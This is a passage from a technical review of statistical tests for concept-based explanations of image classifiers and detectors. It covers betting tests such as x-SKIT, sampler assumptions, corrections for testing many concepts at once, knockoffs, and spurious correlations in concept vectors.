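Setting β₂ to zero makes the output independent of Z₂, and setting β₁ to zero makes it independent of Z₁ given Z₂ and Z₃. In a single case with Z₃ = 0, Z₂ can't affect the output because the formula multiplies it by zero. Each test ran 100 times with up to 1,000 samples and a significance level of 0.05.

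With a Gaussian kernel, all three tests controlled false positives and rejected faster as the effect grew. With a linear kernel, the conditional test never rejected, however large β₁ was. A linear kernel compares only certain averages, so it can miss differences between distributions no matter how much data is used. The 100 repetitions give a fairly rough estimate of the rejection rate. Five rejections, for instance, would be compatible with true rates from about 2% to 11%.

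The second check used a neural network trained to count coloured digits in a grid of 16 cells. The researchers made the count of red threes depend on the counts of green fives and orange threes. An image usually had three red threes if the product of the other two counts was at least 3, and usually two otherwise. The network counted with over 99% accuracy.

SKIT correctly treated blue twos and purple sevens as irrelevant to the predicted number of red threes. With a Gaussian kernel, c-SKIT was also correct about blue zeros, which affect red threes only through green fives. But with just 100 samples, it ranked the irrelevant blue twos above green fives. For single images, x-SKIT with up to 400 samples almost always found green fives important when the image contained at least one orange three, and controlled false positives when it contained none.

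In both checks, the researchers could sample from the exact conditional distributions. The results support the mathematics and the code, but do not show how the tests perform when the tester has to estimate those distributions.

### Important, but did the model use it?

The digit experiment shows that x-SKIT can report a concept as important even if the model makes little or no use of it. A network that counts red threes with over 99% accuracy must rely mainly on the red threes, so erasing the green fives from an image would presumably not change the count. x-SKIT still reports green fives as important because images with more of them tend to contain more red threes, which the network counts.

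Teneggi and Sulam compared their results with attribution maps from Grad-CAM. The maps highlighted only the red threes, and the researchers regard this as a weakness of pixel-level explanations, which can't reveal the role of the green fives. The maps are probably closer to the truth about what the model used, but x-SKIT is more useful for learning what the predictions are associated with, which might matter to an auditor concerned about skin colour or gender.

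The two questions are more likely to have the same answer when S includes the features that the model uses. If the tester also fixed the number of red threes, the green fives would add almost no information. A rejection is therefore good evidence of reliance only if S covers the likely alternatives. Some doubt remains because nobody can list every feature a network might use.

### Results on photographs

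The experiments on photographs used eight models that relate images to text, including several versions of CLIP. Their text encoders turn a phrase such as "A photo of a zebra" into a vector. The class score is the similarity between this vector and an image's embedding. The same encoders supply vectors for the concepts, so the tester needs no labelled concept images.

Teneggi and Sulam compared their tests with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), which replaces the end of a network with a linear model based on concept values. They used the F1 score to measure how well each method's important concepts matched human annotations. This score combines the share of selected concepts that are correct with the share of correct concepts that are selected. They also measured how similar each method's concept rankings were across the eight models, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

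| Dataset | Method | F1 score | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | SKIT | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| AwA2 | c-SKIT | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| AwA2 | PCBM | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| CUB | x-SKIT | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Imagenette | SKIT | – | 0.51 |
| Imagenette | c-SKIT | – | 0.54 |
| Imagenette | x-SKIT | – | 0.59 |
| Imagenette | PCBM | – | 0.45 |

The x-SKIT figures are for tests that fix one other concept.

AwA2 contains 37,322 images of 50 animal species, with 85 attributes labelled for each species as a whole. For ten species, the researchers tested ten attributes that the species has and ten that it lacks, then counted the ten highest-ranked as important. An F1 score of 0.65 therefore means that 6.5 of the top ten were correct on average, compared with five for a random choice. The c-SKIT average of 5.7 is barely better than chance. The published attribute list also gives dalmatians the same entries as elephants,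 including tusks and tough skin. Unless this is only an error in the table, the results for dalmatians are meaningless.

The researchers counted the top ten because most attributes had rejection rates above the significance level. This is plausible for a test of association, because the value for "plankton" may well vary with the panda score across photographs of many animals. It also means that rejecting the global null hypothesis gives little information about a concept.

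The CUB results look much better. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with 312 attributes labelled in each photograph. The researchers ran x-SKIT on 100 photographs, with up to 200 samples per test. For each photograph, they tested seven present attributes that were especially typical of the species and seven absent attributes chosen at random. They used the human labels as concept values and drew embeddings from photographs with matching labels.

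This design makes a high F1 score likely even if the model ignores the attributes. Suppose an attribute appears in 5% of all photographs and in every photograph of one species, which makes up 0.5% of the dataset. Fixing the attribute as present raises that species' share of the draws from 0.5% to 10%, so any accurate classifier will give the species a higher average score, whatever features it uses. Fixing another attribute as absent, when it also appears in 5% of photographs, leaves the other 95%, so the scores hardly change. The experiment shows that x-SKIT can separate typical attributes from absent ones, but not that the models relied on the typical ones.

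Using human labels also avoids the question of whether a concept vector measures its concept. Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, is closer to normal use because the concept values come from the models, but it has no concept labels to check the answers against. The researchers used x-SKIT on 20 photographs and found a rank agreement of 0.59, compared with 0.81 on CUB. They attribute the lower agreement to the predicted concept values and the approximate sampling. The published text gives the Imagenette figure as 0.71, but its table gives 0.59.

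The 0.71 is the share of concepts on which two models agreed about importance. Much of this agreement could be due to chance if the tests reject often. If the tests found 80% of concepts important for each of two unrelated models, the models would agree on 68% of concepts by chance.

One Imagenette example shows why a test for single images is useful. "Fishing" may not matter for the class "English springer", a breed of dog, over the whole dataset, but x-SKIT found it important for a photograph of a springer in water. PCBM had ranked "fishing" among the least important concepts.

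### The sampler has to be right

All the guarantees for c-SKIT and x-SKIT assume that the tester can sample from the true conditional distribution. Teneggi and Sulam list this requirement first among their limitations. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) makes the assumption explicit by including the sampler's distribution in the null hypothesis. A rejection may then mean that the output depends on the concept, or only that the sampler is wrong.

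A bad sampler can produce false positives in c-SKIT even if the output does not depend on any concept. In the dog example, sticks appear in 30% of photographs with a tail and paws and 5% of the others. A sampler that put sticks in 17.5% of both groups would get the relation between sticks and tails wrong. The test compares the concept values as well as the scores, so with enough images it would reject because of this error alone.

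For Imagenette and AwA2, the researchers estimated the distributions by giving each image a weight that falls with the distance between its concept values and the fixed ones. They set how quickly the weights fall so that the weighted images were equivalent to 2,000 equally weighted ones. For x-SKIT, they drew values for the remaining concepts and took the real embedding whose concept values were closest.

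Imagenette's training set has 9,469 images, so 2,000 is about a fifth of it, or two classes' worth. "Fixing" a concept's value therefore means allowing a broad range of values around it. The more concepts the tester fixes, the wider each range must be to keep the equivalent of 2,000 images. Teneggi and Sulam acknowledge that raising this number weakens the conditioning, and that in the limit the draws no longer depend on the fixed concepts.

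A limited set of images causes errors even when the matches are exact. Suppose 1,000 images match a photograph's tail and paws values, and 100 of these also match its stick value. Even if sticks make no difference, the average score of the 100 will differ slightly from that of the 1,000 by chance. An ordinary 5% test would give a false positive about 16% of the time with 200 random draws from each group, and about 54% of the time with 2,000. A betting test would have different rates but the same problem. Retraining CAVs many times with the same concept images causes a similar problem.

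This also affects the final step of the CUB analysis. The researchers repeated each test 100 times and called a concept important if more than 5% of the repetitions rejected the null hypothesis. They describe this as statistically valid. But if an irrelevant concept had a true rejection rate of exactly 5%, the observed rate would exceed 5% in about 38% of such analyses. With a true rate of 2%, this would happen in fewer than 2%. The rule is therefore safe only if the individual tests' false rejection rate is well below its nominal limit, and an imperfect sampler makes that less certain.

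*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) describes tests that do not require a known conditional distribution. In one version, the tester pairs cases with similar values of the variables being held fixed, such as two photographs with similar tail and paws values, and bets on which dog score belongs with which stick value. Under the null hypothesis, both ways of matching scores to stick values are about equally likely. The cases must be similar enough for this to hold, and close matches become rarer as the tester adds concepts.

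### Which other concepts should the tester fix?

The choice of S can reverse the result. In the first dog example, sticks make no difference once the tail and paws are known, so for a photograph that shows all three, the null hypothesis is true if S contains "tail" and "paws". If S is empty, fixing the stick value gives an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.50 over all photographs, so the null hypothesis is false. Both answers are correct, so a report that "stick is important for this image" is incomplete without S.

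Fixing more concepts can make an important concept look unimportant. If a tail and paws always appear together, neither adds anything once the other is known. A tester who fixes all the other concepts would find both unimportant, even if the model relies only on those two. With 14 concepts, each one has 8,192 possible sets S, far too many to test. Teneggi and Sulam average over 100 random sets of one, two or four concepts. On CUB, the F1 score falls from 0.93 with one or two fixed concepts to 0.88 with four, as they expected, because each additional concept leaves less for the next to explain.

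Averaging is convenient but hides these differences. If "stick" is important only when S omits "tail", its average rejection rate mostly reflects how often the random sets omitted "tail". To test a specific suspicion, it is better to choose S deliberately and report the result for that set. Testing related concepts as a group would help with redundant pairs like "tail" and "paws". *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which cites Teneggi and Sulam's work, addresses hierarchical testing for concepts.

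### Rejection time as a ranking

Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly the tests reject, because stronger dependence should take fewer rounds to detect. They argue that p-values can't provide this ranking because they don't measure effect size. Stronger effects did lead to faster rejection in their experiments, but they describe statistical guarantees for the rejection times as an open question.

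Rejection time measures how easy a difference is to detect, not how large it is. In most of the single-image tests, the researchers set the kernel's width to the median distance between the observed scores. If all the scores were a hundred times closer together, the width would shrink by the same factor and the payoffs would not change. A concept that moves the score from 0.900 to 0.901 could therefore rank as high as one that moves it from 0.5 to 0.6. The ranking also doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score. The average difference between the two sets of scores would be simple to report alongside the rejection time, and would be more informative for most purposes.

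### What a detector would require

Teneggi and Sulam's experiments on photographs cover only classification, where each image has one embedding and one score per class. Testing a detector would require an embedding and a set of concept values for each candidate box.

Faster R-CNN is the easier case, because the activations for each proposed region could serve as that region's embedding. In SSD, the tester would have to use the activations around a grid cell and compare only boxes that share the same grid and filters. In both designs, the test would use the score before non-maximum suppression. The test could also include a person the detector missed, because x-SKIT does not use the image's own score, but the tester would have to supply the box.

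The tester also needs to define the image area in which each concept is measured. A wheel lies inside the box of a car, but a surfboard may lie outside the box of a person. The tester would then have to measure "surfboard" in a wider region and check that the activations behind the score can reflect the surfboard.

The choice of comparison boxes matters most. If the tester draws from all candidate boxes, most will contain only background. Fixing "surfboard nearby" would then make a box more likely to contain a person, because surfboards in COCO rarely appear without people. Person scores would rise and the test would reject, even if the detector ignored surfboards.

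A fairer comparison would use only boxes that contain a person of similar size and visibility, and would include the sea and the beach among the fixed concepts. But few COCO images with a person also contain a surfboard, and even fewer would match on everything else. For a single suspicious detection, painting out the surfboard is simpler and more direct.

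## Testing many concepts, layers and detections at once

A tester who suspects that a detector relies on surfboards will usually want to check the sea, the beach and a dozen other concepts too. Every extra test is another chance of a false positive. Suppose 20 concepts make no difference to the detections and the tester runs an independent test of each at the 5% level. The probability of no false positives is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the probability of at least one, called the family-wise error rate, is 64%.

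In the best-known example, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel, a small cube of the scanned volume, for a change in signal while the photographs were on display. A common rule at the time, which they used, required a p-value below 0.001 and a cluster of at least three voxels. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Before applying the cluster rule, about eight voxels would be expected to pass the 0.001 threshold by chance.

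When the researchers applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no significant voxels remained, even at a relaxed level of 25%. Many researchers were not using these corrections. In the journal article that followed, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 brain-imaging studies in one leading journal in 2008, of which 74% had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 studies had.

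### How many tests an audit contains

Auditing a detector for 20 concepts in five layers and ten classes takes 1,000 tests. If no concept mattered, testing at the 5% level would produce 50 false positives on average. Testing 500 individual detections instead of the ten classes would take 50,000 tests and produce 2,500 false positives on average.

Testers may also run tests that they leave out of the count. If a tester computes a concept's score in five layers and reports only the most striking one, the false positive rate can reach 23%. If they also try three versions of the concept set and two step lengths, there are 30 variants, and the rate would be 79% if the variants were independent. The true rate is lower because the variants share images and a network, but a reader can't calculate it from the one reported p-value.

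Pfau and colleagues suggest choosing the layer, concept set and step length for which the scores from shuffled labels vary least and the CAV is most accurate. The variation among shuffled scores does not depend on which images really show the concept, so a tester can safely use it to choose a layer. Choosing by accuracy, however, favours layers that happen to fit the real labels. The tester can allow for this by repeating the choice for every shuffle, so that each set of shuffled labels also gets its best-fitting layer.

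### Testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the tester would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Suppose a tester measures the effects of 100 irrelevant concepts, picks the concept with the largest effect, and tests only that one on the same data. Its p-value is the smallest of 100 p-values. If the tests are independent, it is typically about 0.007 and falls below 0.05 99% of the time.

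The selection also exaggerates the size of the effect, because chance has usually increased the largest of many noisy measurements. Bennett and colleagues treat this as a separate error from failing to correct for multiple tests. One remedy they mention is to use half the data to choose what to test and the other half to run the test.

What counts as new data depends on where the test's randomness comes from. When an engineer paints surfboards out of a set of photographs, the randomness comes from the photographs, so she needs new photographs. In a test that shuffles labels, it comes from the concept images, so new photographs of the class are not enough if the same concept images suggested the hypothesis. In x-SKIT, the single-image betting test, it comes from new draws of embeddings. A tester can therefore run x-SKIT on an image chosen for its suspicious attribution map without raising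 the false positive rate, but running it on 100 images and reporting only the strongest result would raise that rate.

A tester who can't split the data can instead use selective inference, calculating the p-value only among the outcomes that would have led to the same choice. Suppose a measurement follows a standard normal distribution when there is no effect, and the tester examines only regions where it exceeds 2. A value of 2.1 has an ordinary one-sided p-value of 0.018. But 79% of chance values above 2 are also above 2.1, so the selective p-value is 0.79. The measurement would have to reach about 3.05 for a selective p-value of 0.05.

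*Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) applies this idea to the regions that an attribution map highlights. The test compares the highlighted region of an image with the same region of a reference image, and takes into account that the map selected the region. A small p-value shows that the two images differ in that region, but not that a concept there affected the model's output. Testing a glCA map this way would require a new null hypothesis about the output and a calculation of which data would have produced the same map.

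### The Bonferroni correction and its cost

For 20 tests at the 5% level, the Bonferroni correction lowers the limit for each p-value to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%. This holds however the tests depend on each other.

The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests largely repeat each other. If 20 tests always gave the same result, the family-wise error rate would be 0.25%, far below the permitted 5%. Neighbouring layers overlap without being identical, as do related concepts such as "sea" and "beach".

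Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. The engineer with 40 photographs needed a count of 26 for a single test, which gave her a power of 95%. If the surfboard is one of 20 concepts, she needs a count of 30, and her power falls to 58%. In an audit of 1,000 tests, she needs 33 and would detect this substantial effect only 18% of the time.

A concept that fails a corrected test may therefore still matter. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) describe how brain-imaging researchers who show only the significant regions lead readers to assume that the effect is zero elsewhere. They recommend showing the other results too, with fainter colours for weaker evidence. Concept testers could likewise publish the estimated effect of every concept they tested and mark the significant ones. This would also show how many tests they ran.

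### Controlling the false discovery rate

A tester who screens hundreds of concepts may accept a few false positives if most of the findings are real. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the rejected null hypotheses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, controls it as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value in position j with jα/m.
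3. Find the last position at which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Reject the null hypotheses up to and including that position.

The table shows an example with 20 tests at the 5% level. The 15 p-values it omits are all above 0.05.

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Limit for any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0014 |
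| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0028 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0035 |

Without correction, the tester would reject all five null hypotheses. Bonferroni rejects one. Benjamini–Hochberg rejects four because the p-value in position 4 is within its limit. These four include the hypothesis in position 2, even though its p-value is above its own limit.

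If no concept matters, every rejection is false, so controlling the FDR at 5% also keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. Once some concepts matter, the FDR is more lenient, and the result for one concept depends on which others are in the audit. Suppose a tester adds 19 obviously relevant concepts, such as "face" and "arm", to a test of whether surfboards matter for "person". If all 19 have tiny p-values, the limit for "surfboard" is 20 × 0.05/20 = 0.05, the same as with no correction. The procedure is still correct, because one false positive among 20 rejections is 5%, but the correction doesn't protect someone who cares only about surfboards. The FDR is more suitable for listing concepts to investigate, and Bonferroni for claiming that the model relies on a particular concept.

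The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also depends on how the tests are related. It holds for independent tests and, as Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001, for a certain kind of positive dependence, in which p-values tend to be small together. Showing that a concept audit meets this condition is hard. Scores for "sea" and "beach" probably rise and fall together, but when a tester trains each texture's vector against the other textures, a score for "striped" that is high by chance can come with a lower score for "dotted".

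Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that works under any dependence between the tests. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.6 for 20 tests. The last column of the table shows the resulting limits. This version rejects nothing in this example, so it does worse than Bonferroni here.

### Several detections in one image

These corrections do not help if the individual p-values are wrong, which can happen when a tester treats detections from the same image as independent. Detections of eight people in one beach photo, for example, are not independent because they share a background, lighting and many of the network's activations.

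Suppose a tester has 100 images with eight detections each, and the concept's measured effects on any two detections in the same image have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average effect is then 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5 times as large as it would be for independent detections, so the 800 detections give about as much information as 178 independent ones. If the average effect is normally distributed, a test that treats the detections as independent has a false positive rate of 36% at a nominal 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, each test would have a false positive rate of about 15% instead of the intended 0.25%.

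The tester can avoid the problem by averaging the detections in each image and treating the image as the unit of observation. Dependence between the tests for different concepts is a separate issue, which a Bonferroni correction can handle.

### How many shuffles are enough?

A permutation test can't produce arbitrarily small p-values. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is one of B + 1 equally likely labellings, where B is the number of shuffles. A valid p-value therefore counts the real labelling too:

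p = (1 + number of shuffles with a score at least as extreme) / (B + 1).

With B random comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for more rigorous statistics in research on the inner workings of networks, notes that 20 random comparisons are enough for a p-value below 0.05. That is true for one test, but correcting for many tests requires far smaller p-values.

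Pfau and colleagues' negative controls for colours and textures would make 35 tests. The Bonferroni limit at the 5% level would then be 0.05/35 = 1/700, or about 0.0014, which takes at least 699 shuffles to reach. Pfau and colleagues used 500, which gives a smallest valid p-value of 1/501, or about 0.0020, so no concept could be significant after correction, however strong its effect.

Their method, RCAV, can still report significant results, because its formula divides the number of extreme shuffles by B and does not count the real labelling. If no shuffle matches the real score, p is zero, which passes any correction. The real score exceeds all 500 shuffles by chance in about one in 501 tests, so the error is small here: the family-wise error rate for 35 tests could be up to 7% instead of 5%. With 1,000 tests it could be far higher, even after correction. If the researchers corrected the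 colours and textures separately, 500 shuffles were enough, since the 20 colour tests need 399 and the 15 texture tests need 299.

An audit with 1,000 tests would need 19,999 shuffles per test. Pfau and colleagues point out that the worst-case computing time rises with the square of the number of layers, because each extra layer adds a test and increases the number of shuffles every test needs. This was one reason they tested only five layers.

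Permutation tests can avoid this problem by building the correction into the shuffling. The tester applies each shuffle to all 35 tests, records the most extreme of the 35 scores, and compares each real score with these recorded extremes. With 19 shuffles, a real score that beats every recorded extreme has a p-value of 1/20, already corrected for all 35 tests. A few hundred shuffles would give steadier results. The correction also accounts for dependence between tests, because related tests tend to produce extreme scores in the same shuffles.

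The scores need rescaling first. Pfau and colleagues found that RCAV scores grow towards the end of the network, so nearly all the largest scores would otherwise come from the last layers. Dividing each score by the typical size of the shuffled scores in its layer would make scores comparable across layers.

Another option is to combine many weak tests into one. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of neurons in image classifiers that perform a recognisable subtask. They compared each group with only 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, so no single group could have a p-value below 0.05. They combined the results for all the groups in a network into one p-value and used Benjamini–Hochberg to correct across networks and methods. The groups they found were important to the network's performance more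 often than random groups would be.

This greatly reduces the number of shuffles, but a significant result shows only that some groups are unusual, not which ones. The formula for combining the results also assumes that the groups are independent, which is doubtful within one network.

### Correcting e-values

Betting tests produce measures of evidence called e-values, and Wang and Ramdas found a counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg for them. The tester sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest, finds the last position k at which the e-value is at least m/(αk), and rejects the null hypotheses up to that position. This controls the FDR at α for any dependence between the tests, without the extra factor of 3.6.

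Teneggi and Sulam use a greedy version of this procedure to rank concepts. At each step, it rejects the concept whose recorded wealth reached the current threshold in the fewest rounds, and it stops when no remaining concept has reached the threshold. For 20 concepts at the 5% level, the first threshold is 20/0.05 = 400, which matches the Bonferroni correction. The second is 200, the third is 133, and so on.

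The greedy version can miss concepts that the standard procedure finds. Suppose two concepts each finish at their highest wealth, 250, and the other 18 never reach 20. In the standard procedure, the second-largest e-value is 250, which exceeds 200, so the tester rejects both null hypotheses. In the greedy version, no concept reaches the 400 required at the first step, so the procedure stops there and rejects neither.

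The justification for the greedy version also has a gap. Teneggi and Sulam rely on a lemma that holds for e-values. A concept's wealth is an e-value at a round chosen in advance, or at a stopping point that depends only on the data so far. But the greedy procedure searches the finished records for the round in which a concept reached its threshold, and that threshold depends on the other concepts' results. In effect, it uses each concept's highest wealth, which is not an e-value. An e-value's mean is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, but wealth starts at 1, so its maximum is never lower than 1 and must be higher on average. The lemma therefore does not directly guarantee the result when concepts are strongly dependent.

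A tester can close this gap by setting a stopping rule for each test in advance, such as stopping when its wealth reaches 400 or after 1,000 rounds, and then applying the standard procedure to the wealth at which each test stopped.

The correction adds relatively few rounds when the effect is strong. If wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, it reaches 20, the threshold for a single test, after 17 rounds. A Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 400 for 20 tests, which takes 33 rounds, and to 20,000 for 1,000 tests, which takes 55. A permutation test with separate corrections would need 50 times as many shuffles for 1,000 tests as for 20.

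### Selecting concepts with knockoffs

Knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues developed for general statistical use, control the FDR without computing p-values. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) applies them to concepts. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a concept's values that has the same relationships with the other concepts as the original, but is generated without using the class labels. If "beach" often appears with "sea", the knockoff of "beach" should also tend to be high when "sea" is.

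The tester fits a linear model that predicts the class from all the concepts and all their knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. Each concept j then gets a score

Wⱼ = |weight of the concept| − |weight of its knockoff|.

An irrelevant concept is no more useful than its knockoff, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The tester selects every concept with a score of at least t, where t is the smallest positive threshold that satisfies

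(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q,

and q is the permitted FDR. If 20 concepts score at least 0.3 and one scores −0.3 or less, the ratio is 2/20, which is just low enough for a q of 0.1.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method can't select just a few concepts. Even with no strongly negative scores, at least 10 concepts must pass the threshold when q is 0.1, and at least 20 when q is 0.05. With 20 concepts and a q of 0.05, the tester would select either all of them or none.

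Xu and colleagues first tested the method on CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. They generated artificial class labels from a few randomly chosen concepts, so they knew which concepts mattered. In averages over ten trials, knockoffs kept the FDR below the chosen limit of 10% and found more of the relevant concepts as the effects grew. Selecting every concept with a non-zero weight in an ordinary penalised model gave an FDR above 10% in most cases.

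With real class labels, knockoffs selected more than 80% of the concepts. On a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, these included colour and brightness, which should not help to identify a digit. The researchers explain that the method treats a concept as unimportant only if its weight in the best linear model is exactly zero, which is rarely true of a concept learned from data. The selections may therefore be correct under this definition but useless in practice. A larger dataset would make the problem worse, because the method could then detect smaller nonzero weights.

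Their solution was to add a penalty during training so that the model gives only a few concepts non-zero weights. This reduced the number of selected concepts, and colour and brightness were no longer among them. But the penalty changes the model, so a tester can't use it on a finished detector.

The method also tests which concepts help predict an image's true class, not a particular model's output. To examine a detector, the tester would have to replace the class label with the detector's score. The observations would still need to be independent, so using one detection per image would be safer.

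### Screening random directions

In *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, Janik and Sankaran (2022) start without named concepts. They draw hundreds of random directions in a layer, look for those with an unusual effect on the output, and then try to work out what those directions represent. They compare this to genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes hoping to find a few linked to a disease.

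The researchers first considered computing a p-value for each direction's TCAV score and applying Benjamini–Hochberg. This would be slow because they wanted a new set of random comparison directions for every test to keep the tests independent. They also found that some directions had positive sensitivity for every example in a class. They write that such a direction must have a p-value of zero, but by their own formula its p-value would be the share of comparison directions that score just as high, which can be large.

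They therefore used the local false discovery rate, which estimates the probability that a direction is uninteresting, given its score. The score was the standard deviation of the direction's sensitivities across the examples. The method assumes that most directions are uninteresting and fits a reference distribution to the bulk of the scores, so directions far in the tails have a low local false discovery rate.

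They tested this on simulated data with 2,000 points in a square. One class was a small circle in the centre, and the other two were the areas above and below it. They trained a small network with 20 hidden units to tell the classes apart, then screened 500 random directions. The directions selected for the upper and lower classes were mostly vertical, matching the mainly horizontal border between them. Those selected for the circle varied widely, as expected for a round border.

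The results are plausible, but the researchers judged them by eye and did not measure how many selections were false. It is also unclear what would count as a false selection, since almost any direction has some effect on the output. The method finds directions that are unusual compared with most others. Its score can also miss a strong, consistent effect. If a direction has a sensitivity of exactly 2 for every example, the standard deviation is zero, so the method would not select it.

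Janik and Sankaran describe their approach as exploratory, and exploration is its best use. A tester could screen directions on one set of images, find photographs that illustrate the most unusual directions, and name those directions. The tester would then need new images to test whether these concepts matter.

### When the null hypothesis is wrong

A correction for multiple testing controls false positives only if each individual test is valid. The voxels in the dead salmon's brain scan were mostly noise, and the usual tests produced about as many small p-values as chance would across thousands of tests. A stricter significance threshold was therefore enough to remove the false positives.

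In Pfau and colleagues' negative controls, TCAV's t-test still had a 100% false positive rate after a Bonferroni correction, because the test's null hypothesis is false even for many arbitrary directions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction. In its simplest example, activations from a language network with random weights seem related to whether a film review is positive, but the paper predicts that this result would disappear after correcting for the number of tests. In harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a network with random weights. The correction would not remove such an effect, because it is real, but it would be a mistake to interpret it as something the network learned.

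## Spurious correlations in the concept data and in the model

A concept test can support the wrong conclusion even with a sound null hypothesis and a correction for multiple testing. Suppose a tester moves the activations of a beach photograph along a vector for "surfboard", and the score of a detected person changes by more than it does for any of 500 vectors trained on shuffled labels. The vector may represent something that often appears with surfboards in the concept images, such as the sea, and the detector may use the sea. Or the vector may represent surfboards, and the detector may rely on them even though it should not need them to recognise a person. Both explanations involve a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the concept or the class in the data without being necessary to it. The first problem calls for better concept images, while the second may call for better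 training data.

The concept test can't tell these cases apart, but edits to the photograph can:

| What is true | Moving along the "surfboard" vector | Painting out the surfboard | Replacing the sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector has captured the sea, and the detector uses the sea | Score changes | No change | Score changes |
| The vector represents surfboards, and the detector uses surfboards | Score changes | Score changes | No change |
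| The vector has captured the sea, and the detector uses surfboards | No change | Score changes | No change |

In the last row, the concept test would clear a detector that does rely on surfboards.

### Companions in the concept set

If 90% of the surfboard images and 10% of the comparison images show the sea, a probe that detects only the sea classifies 90% of all the images correctly. New images from the same collection have the same imbalance, so the probe will score about 90% on those too.

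For the difference of means, the effect on the vector is easy to calculate. Let s be the shift in activations that a surfboard causes and m the shift that the sea causes, and assume that the two shifts simply add up. The sea contributes 0.9m to the mean of the surfboard images and 0.1m to the mean of the others, so

μ₁ − μ₀ = s + 0.8m.

The sea fills much more of a photograph than a surfboard does, so m may well be longer than s. If m is three times as long as s and at right angles to it, the vector is 67 degrees from the surfboard direction and 23 degrees from the sea direction.

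Nicolson and colleagues varied the strength of such a link in their artificial images. In one version, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, a small similarity appeared. When red and triangles occurred only together, the two vectors were nearly as similar as repeated vectors for a single concept. No method could have separated the two concepts in that last version, because no image showed one without the other.

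Concepts that exclude each other also affect each other's vectors. The vectors for different colours pointed partly away from one another, so the "red" vector also stood for "not blue" and "not green". A tester who moves activations along the "red" vector therefore changes blue and green as well.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a false alarm of this kind. They trained a network to classify skin lesions using images that never contained a particular artefact, an artificial microscope lens. They then examined the network with nine sets of images, pasting the lens into a larger share of the melanoma images in each set, so that the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network was the same each time and could not have learned to rely on the lens.

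A linear probe's score for the lens nevertheless rose with the correlation, reaching as much as 12% of the total across 18 variables, compared with 5.6% for an equal share. This is probably because the network's last layers encode melanoma. If most melanoma images in the test data contain a lens, a probe can predict the lens from the melanoma. The score was correct in that the lens was predictable from the layer, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network uses the lens.

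### Probes trained on another probe's mistakes

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can detect a concept using only the things that often appear with it. For "horse", they trained a second probe whose only positive examples were 50 images without horses that an ordinary probe had mistaken for horse images. On average, such probes reached 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

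The researchers also compared the two vectors for each concept and found an average cosine similarity of 0.62 over the 148 concepts. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, had a similarity of 0.44, and the most similar pair of different concepts was "countertop" and "toilet", at 0.535. The researchers concluded that a significant part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

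As a follow-up, they removed the part that the two vectors share. With both vectors at length 1, the formula is

v_cured = v − (v_fp · v) v_fp,

where v is the ordinary vector and v_fp is the one trained on false positives. At a cosine of 0.62, this takes away 38% of the vector's squared length. The researchers then generated synthetic images that match each vector as closely as possible. The images for the original "car" vector contained patches of road and vegetation, which were much fainter for the corrected vector. This is a plausible sign that the subtraction removed the surroundings, but it rests on a visual impression.

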